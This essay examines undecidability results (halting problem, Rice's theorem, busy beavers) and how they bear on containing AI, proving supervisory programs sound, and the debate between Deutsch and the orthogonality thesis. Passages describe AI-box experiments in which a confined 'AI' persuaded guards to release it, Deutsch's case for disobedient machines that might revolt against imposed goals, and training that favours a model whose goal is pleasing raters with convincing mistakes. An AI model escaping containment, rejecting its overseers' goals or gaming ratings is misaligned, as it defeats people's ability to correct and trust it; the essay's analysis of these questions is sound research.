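Hamkins and Nenu point out that the theorem also applies to a single universal machine. No program can tell, for every input, whether that machine will halt, because the input can contain any program. Turing's own question, whether a program will print digits forever, is harder, because correct answers to all halting questions would not be enough to answer it in every case.

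A more intelligent tester would have the same limit, as the physicist Matthew Fox argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024). An intelligent machine is a physical device, and nothing in known physics suggests that a device could compute a function that Turing machines can't. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster, but a Turing machine can simulate them.

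### From halting to everything else a program does

Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that is an obstacle to Yampolskiy's list of minds, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It concerns what programs compute if any two programs that stop on the same inputs, with the same outputs, either both have it or both lack it.

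Never outputting 7 is a property of this kind. Suppose a tester could decide whether any given program has this property. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 if p halts on x, and otherwise outputs nothing. The tester could therefore be used to decide whether p halts on x, which no program can do in every case.

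The argument extends to other properties if we replace "outputs 7" with "behaves like A", where A is some program that has the property. This works if a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If such a program has it, we choose an A that lacks it and apply the argument to the opposite property.

Even one short program can be hard to predict. Let p be the machine from the previous section that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. The new program outputs 7 if and only if there is an exception, so proving that it never outputs 7 means proving the conjecture.

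But Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, as Fox emphasises. For any single program, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is a correct tester, and we can often tell which. The alternating program's table has no rule that writes a 7, so the program will never write one. The same check works for any table without such a rule. It shows that a universal machine that uses only 0s, 1s and blanks will never write a 7, even though we can't predict in general whether that machine will halt. The check can't identify programs that have a rule for writing a 7 but never use it.

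### Busy beaver numbers

Sorting Turing machines by size lets us measure the difference between all programs and some programs. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the most steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. This number, called S(n), is one version of the busy beaver function.

Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether any n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape. For example, S(4) is 107, so a four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will never halt. An upper bound on S(n) would work too. So no program can compute S(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. S(n) therefore eventually outgrows every computable function.

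| States | Possible tables of rules | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | unknown |

These tables may omit rules, and a machine halts when it reaches a step that has no rule. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. The bbchallenge Collaboration, an online group of mostly amateur researchers, proved it in 2024.

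Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof avoids checking all 16.7 trillion tables one by one. It starts with an empty table and adds a rule only when the machine needs one. If the first rule is "write 0, move right, stay in the same state", the machine moves right forever, whatever the other nine rules are. This settles about 794 billion tables. If the first rule leads to a second state instead, the machine needs a rule for that state, which can write either symbol, move either way, and enter either of the two states already used or one new one, giving 12 possibilities. Continuing like this produces the shorter list of 181,385,789 machines from the previous section.

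The group then wrote deciders, which *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines as programs that take a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Each decider recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour. Some look for loops, and most of the others look for a closed set, which is a collection of situations that the machine can enter but never leave, and in which it never halts.

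The alternating program provides a simple example, using the set of all situations in which the head is on a blank square and every square to its right is blank. The program starts in one of these. In each of its four states, its rule for a blank square moves the head right, onto another blank square with only blanks beyond it. The machine therefore always stays in the set and always has a rule to follow. The proof works even though the set also includes many tapes that the program never produces. One technique of this kind settled more than 99.87 per cent of the machines that the loop checks had left undecided.

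Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #17, took almost 7,000 lines.

In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, released a program that left only 43 five-state machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented code were very hard to check. Errors in the new proof would also have been easy to miss, so an anonymous contributor, mxdys, put all of it into Coq, including the list of machines and the deciders. Coq checks it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Readers who trust Coq need to examine only the theorem and its definitions, which fill 121 lines. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), volunteers completed a translation into another proof assistant, Lean, that month, most of it made with Claude.

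### The six-state machines

The longest known six-state run, found in June 2025, has so many steps that describing their number takes three towers of powers of ten (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on). The first tower is about eight tens high. Its value is the height of the second tower, whose value is the height of the third, and the run has more steps than the value of the third. Nobody can reach the end of such a run by simulating it one step at a time.

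BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 964 undecided machines on 8 September 2026 and 608 on 30 October, counting equivalent machines as one. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

Whether some of the remaining machines halt depends on hard problems in arithmetic. The best known is Antihydra, which starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the current number x is even, the machine replaces it with 3x/2 and adds 2 to the counter. If x is odd, the machine replaces it with (3x − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from the counter. It halts if it meets an odd number when the counter is already at 0. The first ten numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303. Seven are even and three are odd, so the counter then stands at 11.

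If odd and even numbers came up like fair coin tosses, the counter would tend to rise, and the chance of its ever falling 1 below any given level would be about 0.618. Antihydra's counter is so high that it would have to fall by more than a billion for the machine to halt, which by this estimate has a probability of about 10^−224,394,395. But the numbers follow a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that they behave like coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor models of this kind have given a probability of 1 that a machine would halt when it was later proved never to halt.

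*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system based on the Gemini model that found rules like Antihydra's for eleven undecided machines nobody had analysed before. The system proved in Lean that the rules describe exactly what each machine does. This turns the question of whether each machine halts into a question about numbers, but doesn't answer it.

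A single mathematical result can also settle whether a much larger machine halts. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis did this for a 120-state machine, which Joseph Shunia had presented in September 2026 as a smaller replacement for the 744-state machine. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut the Lean version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

For some machines, though, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove whether they halt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF's axioms are not enough to prove that it never halts. Proving it would require accepting stronger axioms. The September bulletin lists a 256-state machine that does the same for ZFC, which is ZF plus one axiom.

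### Deciding whether a program would cause harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) applies the halting theorem to dangerous machines. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, simulates T on I, and then harms people. Simulating T harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. A program that could always determine whether a run would do harm could therefore solve the halting problem. This argument is valid, and it is the same as the one about outputting 7, with harm in place of the 7.

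They also conclude that containing a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, is impossible. They define a containment procedure as one that prevents every harmful run and allows every harmless one, so it would have to predict harm perfectly. A weaker procedure, which allows a run only when it has a proof that the run is harmless, would still prevent every harmful run. It would also stop some harmless runs, perhaps most of them, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

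A guard could also act during the run. HaltHarm runs the harmful procedure after T has finished. An interpreter that checks every outside action before carrying it out could let T run and refuse the harmful procedure if the program reached it, without knowing in advance whether it would. Recognising harm in a real action may be very difficult, but not because of the halting theorem.

The theorem is about all programs, but a designer who has to understand only one may face the same difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains an operation that harms people. If, for any Turing machine, some input can make the program run that machine and then do harm, no method can predict for every input whether the program will do harm. Likewise, no method can predict for every input whether a universal machine will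 halt.

However, the ability to simulate any program doesn't lead to this by itself. The universal machine that writes only 0s, 1s and blanks can simulate a program that writes 7s, but it never writes a 7 itself. It may write a code for 7, and a person reading the tape may act on it. The argument works only if a simulated program can trigger the harmful operation, which depends on how the designer connects the two.

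Alfonseca and colleagues also reject formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. They think it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because a program in a general-purpose language can still be verified. For example, the 133 million five-state machines that never halt have all been proved not to halt. The point about input is stronger, because proving that a program will not harm people requires an exact description of people, harm and the program's surroundings, which nobody has.

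Their paper compares the problem with busy beavers and mentions about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had been able to prove whether they halt. Proofs now exist for all of them. A superintelligence would be far more complicated than a five-state machine, but the comparison no longer suggests that even small cases of an undecidable problem are too hard to solve.

### When it matters how a program computes

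Fox objects that Rice's theorem often doesn't apply to the traits we care about in a machine. The theorem covers a trait only if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Fox calls such traits semantic and all others syntactic. For example, having exactly five states is syntactic, and we can decide it by counting the states.

Fox argues that containment is syntactic too. A program might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and give the same answer as a program that never wrote it. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, so only the second program is contained. He also suggests that intelligence involves speed, since few people would have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. Any program can be slowed down without changing its answers, so a trait that includes a time limit is syntactic. Fox concludes that Alfonseca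 and colleagues were wrong to use Rice's theorem here, and that whether these traits are decidable remains open.

He is right about Rice's theorem, but the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues starts from the halting problem instead, and a similar proof works for some syntactic traits. Suppose the secret is the symbol 7, and a program counts as contained if no 7 ever appears on its tape. A program that simulates T on I using only 0s, 1s and blanks, and then writes a 7, is contained if and only if T never halts on I. Containment in this sense is therefore undecidable, even though it is syntactic. Turing proved in 1936 that this question, whether a program ever prints a given symbol, is undecidable.

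Fox accepts that syntactic traits can be undecidable, and he suspects that containment is one of them. His evidence includes five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, used a chat interface to try to persuade another person to let him out, and succeeded three times. These results are evidence that human guards are unreliable, but they don't address whether a program could inspect another program and decide if that program is contained.

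Time limits make more of a difference. If a machine must answer every input within 1,000 steps, it can read at most 1,000 squares of its tape. That leaves finitely many cases to check, so we can in principle decide whether it ever outputs 7. But if longer inputs may take more time, the question can become hard again. For example, a program could take a number n, check all even numbers up to n, and output 7 if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and 0 if it doesn't. This program always halts, and we can work out a time limit for each n, but proving that it never outputs 7 still means proving the conjecture.

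### Building from parts already proved sound

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can check every AI system, and recommend building systems that don't need such a check. They assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A designer then starts with a few parts that always satisfy the judge and a few ways of combining them that preserve this property. The designer can build an unlimited number of systems this way, and all of them will satisfy the judge.

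Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers limit the length of its answers. If an agent calls the model in a loop, the whole run is no longer guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter covering the whole run, or with a part of the model that forces it into a final state. They suggest allowing about 32 final states, few enough for a group of specialists to examine each one carefully.

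If a model always halts, a filter can guarantee acceptable outputs, whatever the model contains. The system runs the model and passes its output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a standard output that the judge is known to accept.

They claim that guaranteed halting also makes alignment decidable, meaning one could determine whether the judge would accept everything the system does. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, since one can in principle try all 2ᴸ of them, but it is false if inputs can be any length. The program that looks for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture up to n, and outputs 7 if it finds one, always halts, but that doesn't make it easier to determine whether it ever outputs 7. No general method can determine this for all such programs, because we can replace the Goldbach search with "run T on I for n steps", and the new program outputs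 7 for some n if and only if T halts on I.

Combining programs that have a desired property also requires care, because the result may lack it. If two programs always halt, running one on the output of the other always halts too. But if each of two programs always returns a number within 4 of its input, running them in sequence may return a number 8 away from the original input. Melo and colleagues do require that the ways of combining parts preserve the property, but meeting that requirement may be most of the work.

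The filter can be no more reliable than its judge, and Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge that evaluates one output at a time might accept every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole. Melo and colleagues also point out that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system.

### Moral judgement and consciousness

Other arguments use undecidability to show that machines lack some human quality. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that, because of the halting problem, machines can't tell before running their algorithms what the outcome will be, or whether they will find a solution or search forever.

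The halting problem alone doesn't establish a moral difference between machines and people. The theorem shows only that no program can predict halting in every case. A formula gives the number of steps the adding machine takes, and another program could use it to predict when that machine will halt. A machine that has to make moral decisions needn't predict the behaviour of every possible program. It could also have a step budget, which would guarantee that its deliberation ends, though perhaps without a good answer. An argument for a moral difference would have to show that morality requires a general ability to predict whether a line of thought will end, and that people have this ability. People often start thinking about a moral problem without knowing whether they will ever solve it.

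Fox reaches a different conclusion about moral machines. He imagines a self-driving bus with twenty children on board and less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If the program takes too long to decide, the bus goes over the cliff. He therefore suggests that a moral machine must be reasonably fast, which would make morality a syntactic trait, so Rice's theorem would not apply to it. The example is also a problem for the filter, because "do nothing" is not a safe standard output for this bus. But no theorem settles which of the three outcomes is best, and until somebody defines a moral decision exactly, the question of whether a program is moral cannot be called decidable or undecidable.

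One can make a similar argument about consciousness. If some programs are conscious and others are not, and if this depends only on what they compute, then by Rice's theorem no test can tell, for every program, whether it is conscious. Both conditions are open to dispute. If no program is conscious, the property is trivial, and answering "no" every time decides it. On many accounts, consciousness also depends on how a system works or develops. Weng's conditions, for example, include motivation that grows out of intrinsic motives, which a table of ready-made answers would lack even if it gave the same replies. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, though they might still be undecidable for other reasons.

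If both conditions hold, the theorem rules out a test for consciousness that works on every machine, but it doesn't prevent us from finding out whether a particular machine is conscious. The lack of an agreed definition of consciousness is a more immediate obstacle, and it would remain even if every program were guaranteed to halt.

### Programs written to be provable

A designer can choose which programs to write, and so can choose ones whose behaviour is easy to prove. The following short program runs any other program p under supervision:

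```
for step = 1 to 1,000,000:
    run the next step of p in simulation, unless p has halted
    if p requests an outside action:
        carry it out only if it is on the approved list
halt
```

This program always halts, because it goes through the loop a million times and each round takes finite time. It also never performs an action that isn't on the list, because only the fourth line performs actions. Neither proof requires predicting what p will do, so both work for every p, including programs nobody understands, as long as p can't change the loop or the list.

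The proofs resemble the one with a closed set. The designer picks a condition that is true at the start and shows that each step preserves it. In the five-state project, researchers had to find such conditions for machines that nobody had designed. Someone writing a new program can choose the condition first and allow only steps that preserve it.

The same method applies to goals. Suppose a program simulates T on I and replaces its own goal once the simulation ends. It keeps its original goal if and only if T never halts on I, so there is no general method for telling which programs will keep their goals. But if a program stores its goal in memory that none of its instructions can change, reading the instructions is enough to prove that the stored goal will stay the same. A separate proof is needed to show that the program's behaviour will continue to serve that goal.

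A proof of this kind covers only what the designer's condition mentions. If the approved list contains only "send a message", a proof can show that the supervising program only sends messages, but it doesn't cover what those messages might persuade people to do.

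## Whether a machine that can understand anything can be given fixed goals

A program will never lose its stored goal if none of its instructions can change it. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues that no such program could be a general intelligence, able to think about anything a person can. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong hold that almost any degree of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

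### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can understand anything that has an explanation. An abridged version of his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) put online, applies this idea to machines. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, says more about goals. Together, the two essays contain roughly this argument:

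1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as we like, so some program can do whatever a human brain does.
2. People differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
3. A general artificial intelligence would have the same ability, so it would be a person.
4. Nobody can know in advance which ideas the solution to a problem will need.
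5. Goals are ideas too. A thinker creates them during the search and keeps changing them.
6. If a program's goals can't change, there are ideas it can never adopt, and sooner or later it will meet a problem that needs one of them.
7. A program with fixed goals is therefore not a general intelligence.

The first premise extends the Church–Turing thesis from calculation to physics. It implies that a suitable program exists but gives no help in writing it.

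Deutsch illustrated the fourth premise in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He imagined a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity, and limited to the subjects that seemed relevant at the time. Hardly anyone had studied the uranium atom, so the machine could not have thought about uranium and would never have invented nuclear power.

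Deutsch's example for the fifth premise is chess. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing their search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it might decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, to invent a different game, or to stop playing. Deutsch therefore thinks the aim should be a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", although he sees no way to test for disobedience, since taking a compulsory test would presumably be an act of obedience.

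He also distinguishes thinking from running an algorithm, which in his strict sense must halt with the result it was designed to compute. If asked to solve a physics problem, he may come back a year later with a solution, the news that there isn't one, or something else entirely. He adds that no one could prove, from a general intelligence's initial state, what it will never think. This is a stronger claim than undecidability, which rules out only a method that works for every program.

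Deutsch regards such a machine as a person, so he considers it slavery to force goals on the machine, and he expects that doing so would eventually lead to a revolt.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom proposed the opposing view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

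In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version. He admits that the thesis is false taken literally, since an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He also sets aside goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what its goal was. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with nearly any other goal.

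Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals in many kinds of situation, whatever goes on inside the machine, while Deutsch uses it to mean the ability to create explanations. The difference matters less than it might seem, because Armstrong expects a superintelligent machine to do better research than any human, and it could hardly do that without finding new explanations.

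Armstrong argues his case by describing ways to build the agents, starting with ideal ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, would maximise any reward signal connected to it, and the Gödel machine works with whatever goal its user supplies. Suppose we asked an agent like AIXI to design the best machine that could really exist for pursuing some goal G. If the design succeeds, even in a thought experiment, then such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies this must also say that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every reason to succeed would fail to build one.

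Armstrong then considers machines with human-level intelligence. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, so such a machine could have any goal that some human has had. To extend the argument to other goals, he imagines a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost any task while remaining just as intelligent. A single machine could reproduce this situation with a capable component whose main goal is to survive and a much simpler one that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the first if there isn't enough.

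His argument for superhuman intelligence uses an Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An ordinary human-level machine with goal G asks the Oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that is best for G. Together, the two machines behave like a superintelligence with goal G, and G can be replaced without changing the Oracle.

Deutsch would presumably object that to answer questions about power stations that nobody has yet imagined, the Oracle must create explanations, which by his third premise makes it a person, who might refuse to answer. The machine with the gun is a clear case of what he calls slavery. Armstrong expects a humanlike component to adopt the imposed goal before long, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, while Deutsch expects it to rebel. Deutsch has more to prove, because he has to show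 that no possible Oracle would answer reliably, while Armstrong needs only one that would.

### Goals that change with knowledge

Some philosophers think that reason leads every sufficiently intelligent agent to the same morality. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of others or contradict themselves. Armstrong replies that this sounds plausible for "rational beings" but absurd for "superefficient algorithms". He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

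Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of orthogonality. The weak form is only the claim that an intelligent agent with any given goal can exist. The strong form is the claim that the choice of goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal itself. The obliqueness thesis, a later objection from 2024, is aimed mainly at the strong form. According to this thesis, goals tend to change as intelligence grows, but they don't all converge.

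One argument for it is that a goal has to be stated in terms of some theory of what exists, and an intelligent agent will improve its theories. Suppose a machine's final goal is to preserve a certain species of frog, and it discovers that the frogs belong to two species that never interbreed. Its original goal doesn't settle whether preserving one of them is enough. Wei Dai's robot, whose goal concerned a grid of coloured cells, had a similar problem with the real world. A programmer could write a rule for the frogs in advance, but nobody has a satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new theories.

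Another argument is that we can't tell an agent's beliefs from its goals by watching its behaviour. Suppose that having an umbrella is worth 8 to a woman if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, while going without one is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent, taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6 on average and leaving it is worth 6.4, so she leaves it. Her brother thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but he cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. For him the averages are about 4.67 and 5.33, which are both five-sixths of hers. The same would be true of any other option, so the two always make the same choice. We can look up a machine's goal if it is stored in a labelled part of its memory, but a brain or a neural network may have no such part.

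Reflection also seems to change what people value. For example, someone thinking about risk may notice that they treat two equivalent bets differently, and change their preferences to remove the inconsistency. This is hard to describe as learning a new fact about how to achieve an unchanged goal.

These are good reasons to doubt the strong form and to expect some combinations of intelligence and goals to be much more natural than others. They are weaker objections to Armstrong's claim that the combinations can exist. The frog machine has to interpret its goal, but nothing in the example makes it abandon that goal.

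### Considering a goal without adopting it

In their debate, Pinker accepted that a creative machine might need access to any kind of knowledge, but asked why it would "need no constraints on goals". Deutsch replied that goals are a matter of morality. Pinker suggested a thermostat as a system with a goal but no morality, and Deutsch answered that a thermostat isn't creative. A creative machine looking for ways to generate electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, which would require values it could change.

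But steam and solar energy are means of generating electricity, so they are instrumental goals. A machine could drop one for the other, and revise its reasons for the preference, without changing its final goal. The uranium example supports the claim that a machine must be able to *consider* any idea, but Deutsch's sixth premise requires that it be able to *adopt* any idea as a goal. The universal machine that writes only 0s, 1s and blanks can simulate a program that writes 7s without ever writing a 7 itself. Similarly, a machine might work through every argument for giving up its final goal, and predict exactly what it would do without that goal, and still pursue it.

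Deutsch's argument is stronger when the problem is deciding what to want. A machine with a fixed final goal might be able to describe a better one but would never act on it, and if being a person includes changing one's life after such a discovery, the machine isn't a person. But this limits what the machine does, and doesn't obviously limit what it can understand. When Pinker asked why a computer couldn't serve us happily forever, Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a computer general. If "general" means free to change any goal, then by definition a general machine can't have a fixed one, and Bostrom and Armstrong can accept this without giving up any of their claims about machines that are merely very capable.

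Deutsch also claims, without relying on a definition, that the more narrowly someone forces a mind into a single channel, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. If this is true, a machine that pursues only one goal would be less dangerous than Armstrong's argument implies. One could test the claim by comparing how machines with more and less revisable goals handle problems new to all of them.

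### The human case

Both sides accept that people are generally intelligent. People also have drives they did not choose, such as hunger and fear from birth and sexual desire later. These drives usually persist, but hunger strikers refuse food and some monks and nuns remain celibate for life.

For Deutsch, the exceptions matter most. In *Creative Blocks* he says that one of the human brain's unique abilities is understanding that obeying its own inborn instincts can be morally wrong. On this reading, evolution gives people some first ideas about what to want, and they can criticise these like any other ideas.

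A defender of orthogonality can point out that the hunger striker is still hungry and refuses food because she wants something else more, such as the release of a prisoner. One of her goals has overridden another, whereas a machine with a single final goal would have no other goal that could override it. Armstrong also uses the variety of human goals as evidence that intelligence doesn't determine them. His examples of highly intelligent people include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. These examples count against the idea that intelligent minds converge on one morality, but they don't show that any of these people was unable to change his goals.

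Twin studies don't settle whether goals can be fixed, because a correlation measures how alike people are, not whether any one of them could have given up a particular goal. Pinker told Deutsch that identical twins raised together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, although they share genes and a home. Deutsch attributes such differences to creativity, as when one twin decides that his autonomy matters more to him than praise. Pinker also considers chance events in brain development as a possible explanation.

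Deutsch's account of prehistory is hard to reconcile with his view that potentially creative beings cannot be enslaved for ever. He believes that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of creative thought, yet almost nobody invented anything, because their societies used rewards and punishments to make them psychologically unable to deviate from tradition. By adulthood, he writes, they "had in effect been reduced to AIs". If he is right, this supports his claim that enforced conformity damages creativity, but it also means that potentially creative beings stayed obedient for far longer than recorded history. These societies suppressed new ideas of every kind, so their stagnation is weak evidence about a machine that is free to think anything but has one fixed goal.

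### New theorems from trained machines

In 2019 Deutsch predicted that to create a general intelligence, programmers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. *Creative Blocks*, as quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, gives a reason. Suppose we want a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. If we could list the acceptable explanations in advance, we would already have them, and the program would produce nothing new.

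One participant in the discussion replied that a test doesn't need such a list. A program can generate hypotheses and check each against the data, much as McCarthy's well-defined problems have a test for proposed solutions. This answers the argument as stated, although many bad explanations may fit the same data as a good one. This difficulty hardly arises in mathematics, because a proof checker can recognise a correct proof that nobody has seen before.

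The mathematics of 2026 is therefore a good test of Deutsch's prediction. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes mathematicians who thought this showed an ability to have original ideas. *AI #189*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of computing each. In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

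The models can't have copied these results from their training texts if nobody had found them before. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a similar check in physics, using problems that physicists had solved without publishing the solutions. Each problem takes a leading researcher about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them.

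So a system that developers train towards set goals can create new knowledge, at least in mathematics. Deutsch can't easily dismiss this as a special case, since he says in the interview *Deutsch Files III* that we find knowledge in mathematics the same way as in other fields. He could still say that a theorem is less than an explanation. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. But a proof that mathematicians can study adds to their understanding, regardless of how much the machine that found it understands.

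Deutsch's own answer is about motives. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of uniting quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, would count as a general intelligence. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it*, the question included the condition that the model could explain why it chose that problem. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. In a fuller response, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

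No machine has met that test. VentureBeat mentions a candidate theory of quantum gravity that AI helped produce in November. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that experiments would have to confirm such a theory before the problem could be called solved. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each new AI result by naming something AI still hasn't done. This isn't quite fair to Deutsch, whose 2019 example already involved a chess player who was free to stop playing. His position has a different weakness. A summary of one of his talks, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress towards general intelligence.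 If so, no number of theorems could count against his prediction about training, which is awkward for a follower of Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. A machine that chose its own problems wouldn't be enough either, because a developer could instruct it to find an important one and give reasons. Deutsch would want to know whether the machine could criticise that instruction and drop it.

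### The goal that the developers meant

Even if Armstrong is right that a machine can combine great intelligence with nearly any goal, training may not produce the combination developers want. The list of all programs contains one for every goal a program can have, but training has to find the right one, and it selects programs by their scores. Armstrong says his argument is mainly a warning to designers that they may fail to install the goal they chose, or install it exactly and later realise they wanted something else.

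Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, raised a related worry in November 2026. Training rewards a model for high scores rather than for what its developers intended, so the model may learn to pursue the scores.

Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions. For 980 of them, the most helpful answer gets the top rating, but for the other 20 a convincing mistake does. A model whose goal is to help gets 980 top ratings, while one whose goal is to please the raters gets 1,000, so training favours the second. The two models behave identically on the 980 questions, so a test that uses only those questions can't distinguish them. If the developers correct the 20 faulty ratings, both models get 1,000 top ratings and training favours neither, but a later mistake by the raters would again reward the model whose goal is to please them.

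Deutsch would not be surprised, since he thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments is "poison" to creative thought. He proposes raising a general intelligence as a member of an open society, with full rights and the freedom to choose its own goals. But its makers then can't be sure which goals it will choose. Deutsch told Pinker that we have no foolproof way of raising moral people either, although he estimated that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society.

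## Accounts of the mind as a universal machine, and the argument from Gödel

Deutsch's premise that some program can do whatever a human brain does leaves open what it is to have a mind. Computationalism is the view that having a mind is carrying out the right computation. If so, a person's motives must also be somewhere in that computation, and computationalists have located them in different parts of it.

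### Preferences in the table of rules

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed one of the first computational accounts of the mind in a series of papers in the 1960s. He started from the states in a Turing machine's table. State q3 of the alternating program, for example, is defined only as the state that the machine enters from q2 and leaves for q4 after writing a 1. Putnam proposed that pain is likewise whatever state relates in a certain way to an organism's inputs, outputs and other states. Philosophers call this view machine functionalism.

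A table for a very simple animal might look like this:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | food | eat | B |
| A | no food | search | A |
| B | food | ignore it | A |
| B | no food | rest | A |

Hunger doesn't appear in the table, but in state A the animal looks for food and eats it, and in state B it does neither. On Putnam's view, that makes A a state of hunger whatever the animal is made of, as far as anything this simple can be hungry. He pointed out that an octopus and a mammal can presumably both be in pain although their brains are very different, so pain is unlikely to be one particular condition of brain tissue.

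In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Putnam used tables whose rules give only the probability of each next state. He thought that the table of an animal that can feel pain would have to include some ability to learn from experience and an order of preference, in which pain signals would rank very low. Nothing outside the table therefore has to supply the animal's preferences.

When the universal machine U runs this table, A and B are only strings of letters on U's tape. U uses its own states to find, compare and copy letters, just as it does when it runs the adding program. If anything is hungry, it is the simulated animal, and only while U is running this table.

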